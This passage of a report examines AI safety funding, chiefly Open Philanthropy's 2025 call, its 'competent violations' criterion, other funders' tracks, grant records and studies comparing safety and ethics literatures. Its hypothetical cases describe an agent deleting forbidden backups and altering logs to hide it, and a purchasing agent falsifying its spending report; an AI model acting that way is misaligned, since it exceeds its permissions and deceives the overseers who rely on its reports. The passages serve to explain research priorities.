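Open Philanthropy sorted its 21 research areas into five clusters. Five areas involved attacking models to find their weaknesses, and five concerned sophisticated misbehaviour. Seven were about making models more transparent, two were more theoretical, and the last two covered other approaches. Eight areas had the star that marked the funder's favourites, and three had the dagger that meant a high bar:

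- designing more transparent kinds of model
- thinking more clearly about the risks from powerful AI
- entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people

Open Philanthropy was worried about superintelligence but discouraged proposals on aligning it. Its guide to the areas, *TAIS RFP*, explained that these topics were promising in the abstract but had made little progress or had attracted more interest than their tractability justified. It added that the funder's staff might lack the expertise to tell a useful proposal from a misguided one. A topic could therefore be central to AI safety in the narrow sense and still be hard to get funded.

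Open Philanthropy wrote that its list of research directions was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant as an objective ranking of importance, so leaving a topic out did not mean that the funder considered it unimportant. But evaluators are most familiar with the work that people in their field already do. If a funder hires its evaluators from a field that defines safety narrowly, its next list is likely to be narrow too, even if nobody intends to exclude anything.

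Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals within the 21 areas and warned that it might ask applicants to connect their work to two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments widely deploy AI systems with roughly human abilities, and some have accidentally developed goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI far exceeds human abilities, and many current safety techniques would probably fail. Neither scenario involves discrimination, surveillance or misinformation by the AI systems of 2025.

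Most of the eligibility criteria in the guide are about method. For example, research on "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, was eligible only if the team tested whether an attacker with full access to the model could recover that knowledge. Researchers who used a model's internal workings to change its behaviour had to compare their results with the best methods that did not use those workings. Specialists in bias could meet requirements like these as easily as anyone else, but none of the 21 areas was about bias.

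One criterion resembles the neglectedness test. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals for small models that do more of their reasoning in plain language people can read, but only if the proposals went further than companies already had reason to go.

The funder was less strict about theory. It accepted research on why neural networks perform so much better than existing mathematics can guarantee, while conceding that such questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI". It reasoned that the answers might lead to better theories of how networks learn, which might help with safety. Research on bias could help indirectly in a similar way, since a biased model has also learned something its designers did not intend. The guide does not invite that argument, though an applicant could have made it.

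### Competent violations

The clearest exclusion is in the first area on the list, "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. In unintentional misalignment, the model does such things without anyone trying to make it misbehave. Proposals in this area were eligible only if they concerned what Open Philanthropy called "competent violations".

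Eligible research studied inputs that lead an AI system to competently pursue an undesirable goal, whether or not anyone told it to. Research on inputs that only make a model hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), misunderstand, make a mistake or get derailed from a harmless task did not qualify.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions on a computer, to reduce its storage costs, and forbids it to touch the backups. One agent misreads a folder name and deletes the backups. Another recognises the backups, deletes them because that is the quickest way to save money, and alters the log to hide the deletion. The company loses the same files in both cases, but only the second agent has committed a competent violation.

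Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there was no clear line between the two. It was looking for actions that serve some goal at several points in time or across variations in the situation. The case would be stronger if the second agent still deleted the backups after researchers renamed the folders and changed the savings target. Most jailbreak research uses a less strict standard. According to Open Philanthropy, a researcher typically only has to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse, or to answer a single question differently.

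Open Philanthropy said it drew the distinction because it expected "incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers made their models more capable. On this view, a grant to reduce hallucination would pay for an improvement that ordinary progress was going to bring anyway, whereas greater capability might make an agent better at hiding what it had done. The argument can hold even if mistakes do harm, but only if they fade as models improve. Whether they have faded is discussed later, with the narrow definition.

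Among eligible proposals in this area, Open Philanthropy had three preferences:

- It preferred research that applied to agents, because a goal is easier to see in a series of actions than in one answer.
- It preferred behaviour that the developer had clearly tried to forbid, because such cases show how well developers can instil rules when they are actually trying.
- It preferred misbehaviour that nobody had asked for to misbehaviour that an attacker had requested. It described this as a preference for safety over security.

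The second preference gives AI companies some influence over the category. If a developer has never written a rule against a harmful behaviour, research on that behaviour is less attractive to the funder, however serious the harm.

The criterion also differs from the definition of accidents that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Their examples include a classifier that gives wrong diagnoses and a speech recogniser that fails on accents. Neither system competently pursues a goal, so neither would have qualified in the first area of the 2025 call.

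"Competent violations" was an eligibility criterion in only one of the call's 21 areas and a preference in two others. For one of those two, research on new ways to prevent a model's worst behaviour, Open Philanthropy gave a different reason, which was that competent violations might be easier to rule out than every kind of failure. A team could aim for a model that never gives competent help with building a bomb, even if it sometimes gives useless advice on the subject.

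The forecast is also more plausible for some mistakes than for others. A more capable model may well give more correct facts and fewer made-up ones. Bias is less likely to disappear this way, because a model can become very good at predicting whom a company will hire by learning whom the company has preferred in the past. Such a model is competent but not obviously pursuing a forbidden goal, a case that Open Philanthropy's explanation does not cover.

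Research on falsehoods and bias could still qualify elsewhere in the call. Under "activation monitoring", Open Philanthropy was especially interested in probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) that could detect whether a statement was true or false. An accurate "lie detector" would help catch many other kinds of bad behaviour. In a starred area on practical uses of methods that examine or alter a model's internals, the funder cited an experiment by Durmus and colleagues and wanted more comparisons like it. They had tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features inside it and found that this worked no better than careful prompting. An applicant could therefore study bias as a test case, provided that the aim was to study the method.

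### Other funders' rules

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track to its main grant round, each with its own evaluators. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life, and a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference by those in power. The fund considers making advanced AI serve both values a moral imperative in its own right and a necessary step towards reducing future risks to humanity.

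The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to the university's researchers, lists the fund's aims for 2025. They include protecting privacy and free speech, giving the global majority more influence over AI, preventing "abuses of power occurring on the basis of unfair discrimination", and resisting monopoly in the development of advanced AI. The last aim is similar to a concern of the Future of Life Institute, which has issued calls on AI and the concentration of power. Someone who studies discrimination could apply under the fund's aims without predicting a catastrophe.

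The fund created separate tracks because it thought that evaluators who had to agree across party lines might neglect a value that mostly one side champions, even if everyone would benefit from it. It therefore chose some evaluators who specifically care about that value. Besides adding a topic to the list, this changed who judged the proposals.

The same gatekeepers, each chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, screened applicants to every track. They could give an applicant an early award called a "speculation grant", and only this grant guaranteed an application a place in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports for its 2026 round that over 95% of the applications evaluated in the past had such a grant, but this figure excludes applications that were never evaluated. In 2025 the fund told the gatekeepers that the new tracks might allow it to consider proposals that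 earlier rounds would not have funded. So the fund thought its previous process had probably been narrower.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants. The fund had expected evaluators in each of the new tracks to recommend $2–4 million. Fairness Track evaluators recommended $1.8 million, about 5% of the total, and Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million.

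The track names are a poor guide to what the grants funded, because evaluators could support any eligible application. For example, Freedom Track evaluators recommended $1.56 million for MIRI, which has worked on existential risk for two decades. But the Fairness Track made a difference for some applicants. Its evaluators recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, while evaluators in the other two tracks recommended nothing.

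The fund kept both tracks in 2026 and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth $2–4 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the new rounds were meant for projects that might not have found support in earlier rounds. Applicants to the climate and animal welfare rounds did not need to work on AI.

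Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, used a broader-sounding label, "trustworthy AI", for its 2026 call. It offered up to $1 million, or $1–5 million or more for larger projects, for technical research on risks from the most advanced systems. A listing on an effective altruism website, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, gives three aims: to characterise misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that apply widely, and to oversee AI systems that exceed human abilities or work in groups. A study of fairness might fit the second aim if its methods also worked for other problems, but the agenda as a whole is close to Open Philanthropy's. This resemblance does not establish who influenced whom, since both funders may have consulted the same kind of researcher.

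These rules differ in how much an applicant has to argue. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships require a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy's governance call required that the work be likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risk, which is somewhat easier to show. In most areas of the technical call, applicants with a suitable topic did not have to make this case in advance, because Open Philanthropy had already made it when choosing the topics.

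### A new name and a separate call

On 15 October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the old name had led some people to think the organisation opposed AI or technological progress in general. The new name was also shorter and left room for work on the benefits of transformative AI, such as faster scientific discovery.

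After the name change, Open Philanthropy kept its priorities, its open calls and its way of evaluating grants, and the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk. It expected to broaden its AI grantmaking over time, but the example it gave was work on very large benefits. It did not mention smaller harms, so the new name did little to help researchers studying bias.

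In June 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a global health call, outside the safety programme, that covered some of AI's less extreme effects. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* asks for work on outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous", which it distinguishes from the catastrophic risks that the Navigating Transformative AI Fund addresses.

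"Discontinuous" here means a sharp break with the past. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, for example, or remove the call-centre and software jobs through which poorer countries have hoped to grow richer. Suggested projects included tracking how AI affects the incomes of people in exposed jobs, such as content moderators, and helping regulators in poorer countries oversee gig platforms and automated hiring. The project to help regulators comes close to AI ethics as most people understand it.

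The call excluded "AI for good" projects, which use AI directly as a tool for health, education or farming, although Coefficient Giving continued to support those through its regular grantmaking. The call was also not a good source of money for purely academic work. The funder was very unlikely to support research without a clear path to impact, and most of the research it funded would have to include public communication or work with policymakers.

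The two programmes covered catastrophes and other sharp breaks with the past, so a harm that was neither could be ineligible for both. If an employer in Ohio uses biased software to fill warehouse jobs this year, the harm is real, but it is not catastrophic and does not depend on AI having transformed the world. Location would not rule it out, because the global health call was open to work in rich countries.

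### Five proposals in the spring of 2025

For a few weeks in early 2025, Open Philanthropy's governance and technical calls were both open. Imagine five teams that applied to both:

- **Hiring audit.** The first team would send pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's name, through commercial hiring software and measure the difference in scores by race.
- **Medical chatbot.** The second would count how often a chatbot invents drug doses and train it to do so less.
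- **Hate speech.** The third would build a classifier to find hateful posts on a social network.
- **Deceptive agent.** The fourth would study a purchasing agent that overspends its budget and then, without any instruction to lie, falsifies its report to the manager.
- **Computing power.** The fifth would design a way for governments to check which data centres are training very large models.

| Proposal | Technical call | Governance call |
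| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring audit | Fails "competent violations" in the first area; no area on bias | Ineligible: no likely major relevance to global catastrophic risk |
| Medical chatbot | Fails "competent violations", which rules out hallucination by name | Ineligible for the same reason |
| Hate speech | No matching area, since the posts are by people and not by a model | Ineligible for the same reason |
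| Deceptive agent | Eligible in the first area, which is starred | Ineligible: better suited to the technical call |
| Computing power | No matching area; the funder pointed such applicants to its governance call | Eligible: compute governance is a named example |

A technical project that matched none of the areas on Open Philanthropy's list could still have been funded, because Open Philanthropy expected to support some research outside the list. But it might have asked the hiring and hate speech teams to connect their projects to AI with conflicting goals or to superintelligence, and neither project, as described, has much to do with either topic.

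The purchasing agent fits the first area almost perfectly. It acts over several steps and, without being asked, breaks a rule its developer would certainly have written down. The team would still need to vary the budget, the manager and the goods to show that the false reports serve a goal. If the agent had merely added up the invoices wrongly, the project would have failed the first area's criterion.

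The medical team could have qualified by changing either its method or the behaviour it studied. A probe that detects when the chatbot is about to state a false dose would fit "activation monitoring", as long as the team compared it with strong alternatives. The patients and the danger would be the same, but the product would be a lie detector that might work on other models. The first area excludes a chatbot that gives a wrong dose by mistake but includes one that recognises its error and conceals it to keep a good rating, even though a patient who takes the wrong dose is equally ill in both cases.

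The hiring team would have done better to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose aim of preventing abuses based on unfair discrimination covers the audit more or less as written. The team would have needed a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round, though. A year later, it could also have applied to Coefficient Giving's global health call with a plan to train regulators in poorer countries to run such audits. To get money from the technical call, it would have had to give up the audit and test whether adjusting a model's internal features reduces bias better than prompting does.

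The hate speech team had the fewest options. It could have built a probe to detect when a chatbot is about to produce hateful text, but that would not help a social network deal with what its users write. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators in the Fairness Track might have liked the classifier the team originally proposed, because hateful posts often target people by race or religion. Evaluators in the Freedom Track, whose aims included protecting free speech, might have objected to it.

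## What the grant records show

The Future of Life Institute's first grants roughly matched the broad call it had issued. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 awards: 32 research projects, one policy centre, and four grants for conferences and education. They total $6.70 million, about 6% of the $105 million that some 300 applicants requested. The same report also gives a total of $7.1 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

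### Where the 2015 money went

The table sorts the awards by their titles and summaries and compares them with the split the Future of Life Institute had expected. Forecasting appears with policy because the call for proposals grouped the two together.

| Subject | Expected share | Awarded | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | about 50% | $4.03 million | 60% |
| Policy and forecasting | about 20% | $1.77 million | 26% |
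| Law, ethics and economics | about 15% | $0.46 million | 7% |
| Education and outreach | about 15% | $0.45 million | 7% |

Whether law, ethics and economics lost half their planned share to computer science depends on how three projects are classified. Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld won a total of $675,000 to build ethical principles into software. The table counts their work as computer science because they planned to write algorithms, but the call had listed machine ethics under law and ethics. Moving the three projects would put computer science at 50% and law, ethics and economics at 17%, very close to the plan, though education would still fall short.

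The biggest award was $1.5 million for Bostrom's policy centre at Oxford, more than four times what any research project received. Four awards dealt with nearer-term social questions: who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, how people can keep control of autonomous weapons, and, in two cases, what AI will do to jobs and the economy. The four awards totaled about $399,000, or 6% of the money.

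No title mentions bias, fairness, discrimination or privacy. Conitzer's project came closest, judging by the summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. His team wanted an AI system to consider rights such as privacy when making moral judgments. The team also hoped that people would notice their own partiality when they compared their judgments with the system's.

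Fairness research may be absent because few or no applicants proposed it, not because reviewers turned it down. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants had been unsure what kinds of research were eligible. It also noticed that deep learning, already one of the most active areas of AI, was under-represented among the winners, and suspected that part of the reason was practical. Reviewers had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because so small a grant was not worth a proposal of up to 15 pages. The same obstacle could have reduced the number of proposals on other subjects.

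### What Open Philanthropy's share paid for

When Open Philanthropy added its $1,186,000, it thought the extra projects would very probably have won nothing from the competition otherwise. By its 2017 review, it was less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but the institute might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

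Open Philanthropy also took most of the credit for the four winners that Amodei had supported on the review panel. Its influence there came from a seat on the panel, so it would not appear in a record of payments.

The review sorted many of the 37 projects by how much difference the competition had made, though with low confidence:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and would probably not have happened without the competition.
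- Six were about policy and strategy, and at least some of those would probably have happened anyway.
- Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work regardless.
- Two went to a rationality training organisation and its summer programme, both of which Open Philanthropy later funded itself.

So for up to 14 of the 37 awards, the money may have barely changed what the recipients worked on. Many of the projects were also small, running for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

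By the institute's count, the winners had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to that output, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. It was more struck that Stuart Russell had argued for including language similar to the institute's in a National Science Foundation call, after an official there contacted him partly because of the 2015 open letter. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part in that.

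The support was also temporary. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the first round of grants was due to end.

### Open Philanthropy's own grants

By the spring of 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million in its AI focus area, an average of about $1.4 million each. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 of its public grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, so one year nearly matched the previous ten. The comparison is loose because the 2025 figure combines two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally.

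The bulletin forecasts about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he hoped for a large increase in AI giving but that there might not be one, because staff were also spending time helping to start new organisations.

The best figures for technical research are in Berger's letter, which reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure would be about 39% of the $400 million, with governance, training and everything else making up the rest. The rest is difficult to divide further because Open Philanthropy's public list gave each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not its subject.

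The focus areas do not separate training from research either. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the record of a grant of about $1.04 million for a course that prepares engineers for technical alignment jobs. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", but it filed $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy, under AI. A total for the AI focus area would therefore include the policy fellowship but not the alignment course.

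Within technical research, grant money did follow calls for proposals. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, counted $28 million in technical grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do. That left about $9 million for interpretability, robustness and every other technical subject. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that many of the evaluation grants had come from a single call for proposals. The percentage is approximate because the analysis took a few hours and classified most grants by name, with some admitted errors, but those errors are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

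The next year's call had a larger effect. Berger credited it with helping to more than triple technical giving. He said the funder issued it when it did because more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, so the field had useful lines of research but was short of money and people. By his account, the progress researchers had already made shaped the call.

### Grants that crossed the line

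Some money did reach people concerned with present harms. Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in 2016, and some holders of its AI fellowship worked on fairness. Because a fellowship supports a person, a fellow's papers on fairness do not establish that Open Philanthropy intended to fund fairness research. The public list does not record what grantees studied, so finding out how common such cases were would require looking up each recipient's work.

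Where the amounts are available, the grants that cross category lines are small. The four awards on liability, weapons and jobs made up 6% of the institute's money in 2015, and none of them was about discrimination. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's lab, which was 0.5% of the total for that funding round.

Newer money for AI's wider effects may not appear in AI safety totals. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on AI and global health is one example, though the amount is comparatively small. Even the $30 million upper limit that Arizona State University reported would be only 3% of the $1 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates the funder will give to AI safety that year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a clearer exception. According to the bulletin, it puts AI's impact on young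 people in the same programme as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. The bulletin estimates that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026, but how much will go to young people is unknown.

### Whether research topics follow grants

If grants decided what researchers study, the subjects that received the most money should have the most papers. A public dataset on the history of AI safety allows a rough test. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation or the award of a grant, and sorted them into 18 lines of work. Each entry has a year, a source and a note of how confident the compiler was. Of these entries, 79 are grants, which total $763.6 million. The compiler also searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for keywords and counted the matches for each year.

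The compiler multiplied the grant dollars recorded for each subject by the field's average number of papers per dollar. This gives the number of papers the subject would have if papers were proportional to funding. Dividing the actual number by this prediction gives a ratio, which is 1 where the two agree.

The ratio for interpretability is about 37. The dataset contains only $1.04 million in interpretability grants, but the number of papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Governance had fewer papers than its grants predict, as did scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot fully check) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents).

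Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an even clearer case. The dataset contains no grants specifically for it, yet the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Companies had adopted the method as a standard step in making chatbots, so researchers had plenty of reason to study it without philanthropic funding.

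AI safety papers also kept appearing after a funder disappeared. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had made $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The number of AI safety papers then doubled, from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and the interest it aroused could easily have outweighed the lost funding.

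Interpretability and human feedback research both grew quickly with little grant money earmarked for them, which counts against the view that funders simply choose the topics and researchers follow. Grants may still have had a less direct influence, since a grant can pay for the training of someone who publishes years later on another subject. Governance grants also pay for work that does not appear in preprints, such as advising officials.

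The test also provides little evidence about the field's outer boundary. The compiler describes only lines of research that belong to AI safety in roughly the narrow sense, and fairness is not among them. The dataset can therefore help explain why researchers in the field chose interpretability over agent foundations, but not why work on biased hiring software ended up outside the field.

### Gaps in the dataset

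Other counts show that the grant entries are far from complete. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives one such count, estimating how much of each funder's giving went to AI safety in 2024.

| Grants | In the dataset | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy, AI grants to date | $177 million in individual grants | over $450 million by spring 2025 (Open Philanthropy) |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research in 2024 | about $28 million | $46 million (Coefficient Giving) |
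| Open Philanthropy, technical research in 2025 | no annual total | $157 million (Coefficient Giving) |
| Open Philanthropy, evaluations | $1.5 million | about $19 million by October 2024 (*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $24.0 million | $13.2 million for AI safety (*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*) |

The entry for Open Philanthropy is too low. The compiler explained that Open Philanthropy had not yet published its totals for 2025, but Berger's letter had given the technical figure in March 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry is too high, probably because it includes grants on other subjects.

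These gaps could change the result for interpretability. Seven of the 21 areas in the 2025 call were about making models more transparent. If only a tenth of that year's $157 million went to interpretability, its total would rise from the recorded $1.04 million to about $16.7 million. The ratio would then fall from 37 to a little over 2, assuming the field's average stayed the same. Interpretability might still have attracted more papers than would be expected from its funding, but the difference would no longer be remarkable.

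The dataset also shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023. That year, Britain committed £100 million (about $125 million) to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, while Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, so governments may well have moved ahead. But most of the government entries are announced budgets, and some cover several years, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The philanthropic entries are mainly grants that funders made or recommended.

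Philanthropy has probably regained the lead since. The dataset records about $335 million in grants from all sources for the two and a half years from the start of 2024. Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone came to more than that. Even in the dataset's figures, philanthropy is ahead over the whole period, with about $415 million to governments' $339 million.

### What funders do not publish

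Even better bookkeeping would leave some gaps, because a general support grant lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, and what it funded may never appear in any record. Open Philanthropy's technical giving rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was its grant to OpenAI. Counting that grant as technical safety research assumes that OpenAI spent the money on such research.

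Some grants are not public, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* could not establish how much Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety through unpublished grants in 2025. The amount may be considerable. If all of the 200-odd technical grants in Berger's letter were on the public list, at most about 25 of its 226 entries would be left for governance and everything else in the two funds.

Rejected applications would be the most useful evidence on whether funders excluded work on present harms, but funders rarely release them. Open Philanthropy said that it could not share the more than 260 proposals that failed in 2015. The list of winners does not show how many of those proposals were about discrimination. If 50 were, the reviewers would appear to have decided to leave the subject out, but if none were, the explanation would be the wording of the call or that researchers had never thought of applying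 to the institute.

The largest omission is probably what AI companies spend on their own research. The dataset's compiler had no figures for what the big laboratories spend on salaries and computing power, and kept about $268 million of investment in safety and security start-ups separate from the grants because investors expect a return. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Outsiders do not know what that promise was worth in dollars. Company researchers wrote much of the early work on interpretability and made human feedback a standard method, so subjects that seem to have flourished without grants may have been funded by companies instead.

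## What studies of publications and of researchers show

Grant records can show where money went, but not whether it changed anyone's research. Several researchers have instead counted papers or questioned the people who write them. Their studies address whether AI safety and AI ethics are separate bodies of research, and whether funding separated them. The evidence is much better on the first question than on the second.

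### Who writes with whom

The largest count, by Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, concerns co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on the ethics or security of AI. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

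One study classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from a safety list, pure ethics if all came from an ethics list, and mixed otherwise. The two literatures were almost the same size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and another 609 papers were mixed. The study then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking coauthors. Its main result is that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field.

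If these authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 50%, given how many links each field had. The method exaggerates the gap between the two figures because an author's label comes from the keywords in that author's own papers. When two people write a safety paper together, its keywords push both towards the safety label, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if everyone picked partners at random. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against networks with shuffled labels or rewired links, but both procedures remove this built-in similarity along with any real preference. A fairer test would compare each pair of co-authors using labels based only on the papers they wrote without each other.

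They also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, which cannot be right. By their own count, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Under their rules, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17% of links that cross between the fields must involve mixed authors, presumably sorted by whichever field dominated their work. Having so many mixed authors is evidence against two completely separate communities, although one incidental keyword, such as "validation" (on the safety list) or "transparency" (on the ethics list), could be enough to make someone mixed.

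Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the safety and ethics fields depend on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety authors and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the best-connected people.

| Chains that run through | Actual network | After shuffling labels | After rewiring links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
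| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changes the result. A small number of prolific people would connect almost any two groups of authors in this network, so the concentration reveals little about safety and ethics in particular. (The paper's abstract attributes the connections to 5% of papers, but the figures are for authors.)

About 23.6% of pairs of safety authors were within five links of each other, compared with 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author. Random labels would have given 21.5% for the cross-field pairs, so the two fields are somewhat separate. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were that close. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety author than of another ethics author, which suggests that ethics research is scattered rather than a close-knit rival group.

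The keyword lists matter even more for the question of funding. The safety list includes interpretability, explainability and jailbreaking as well as existential risk. The ethics list includes AI governance and AI regulation as well as bias, content moderation and job automation. A researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant for AI governance would probably have counted as an ethics author, and a joint paper with an alignment researcher funded by the same grantmaker could have looked like a collaboration between rival fields. Roytburg and Miller, who had no outside funding, list "funding streams" among the things that sustain the divide, along with separate conferences and departments, but they did not collect data on grants.

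### Which problems the two literatures share

Two groups can work on the same problem without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 3,555 papers. For ethics, they used everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took a collection they had made for an earlier review and added work from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. Some of the added papers were preprints, which researchers release before peer review.

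A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The two scores together put a paper into one of four groups:

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines the two fields' concerns | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
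| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was online. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but the scores do not measure whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on noisy sensors, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial bias in bail decisions. Most papers from any two neighbouring specialities would probably fall into the same group, so the 95.4% figure is weak evidence of a rift without a comparison to other pairs of fields.

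The scoring was also hard to do consistently. The two researchers checked 272 papers themselves and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised their judgments where those reasons persuaded them, so the later figures are not an independent check.

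Open hostility was rare on both sides. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other field's framing.

The AI safety and AI ethics literatures both deal with the difficulty of explaining a model's output, unreliable benchmarks, undocumented training data, weak governance and deliberate misuse, but often for different reasons. When a model's input differs from its training data, safety researchers tend to ask how much its performance drops, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. For models that anyone can download, ethics researchers concentrate on who is liable for harm, and safety researchers concentrate on what an attacker could do.

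The two fields overlap most directly on human values. About 30% of the papers that engaged seriously with the other field, whether to build on it or attack it, dealt with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper uses a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address an ethical question, such as whose preferences should count. None of the 59 bridging papers were about technical robustness, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers.

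Facial recognition, racial disparity and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers. Tampering with an AI system's reward signal, collusion between AI systems and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer appeared almost entirely in the safety papers. These safety subjects closely resemble those in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, though that does not establish which came first.

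This study classified papers as ethics research according to the conference where they appeared. A 2025 paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES, but it is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Interpretability is a central subject of AI safety in the narrow sense. Papers like this one account for part of the overlap between the two literatures. Classifying papers by subject would have moved some of them to the safety side and made the fields look more distinct.

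Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of the open confrontation, but they left all three out of their study. Kasirzadeh's funding came partly from Schmidt Sciences, whose 2026 call for safety research was very similar to Open Philanthropy's. This is a small counterexample to the idea that each funder supports only one side.

### Safety research about ordinary systems

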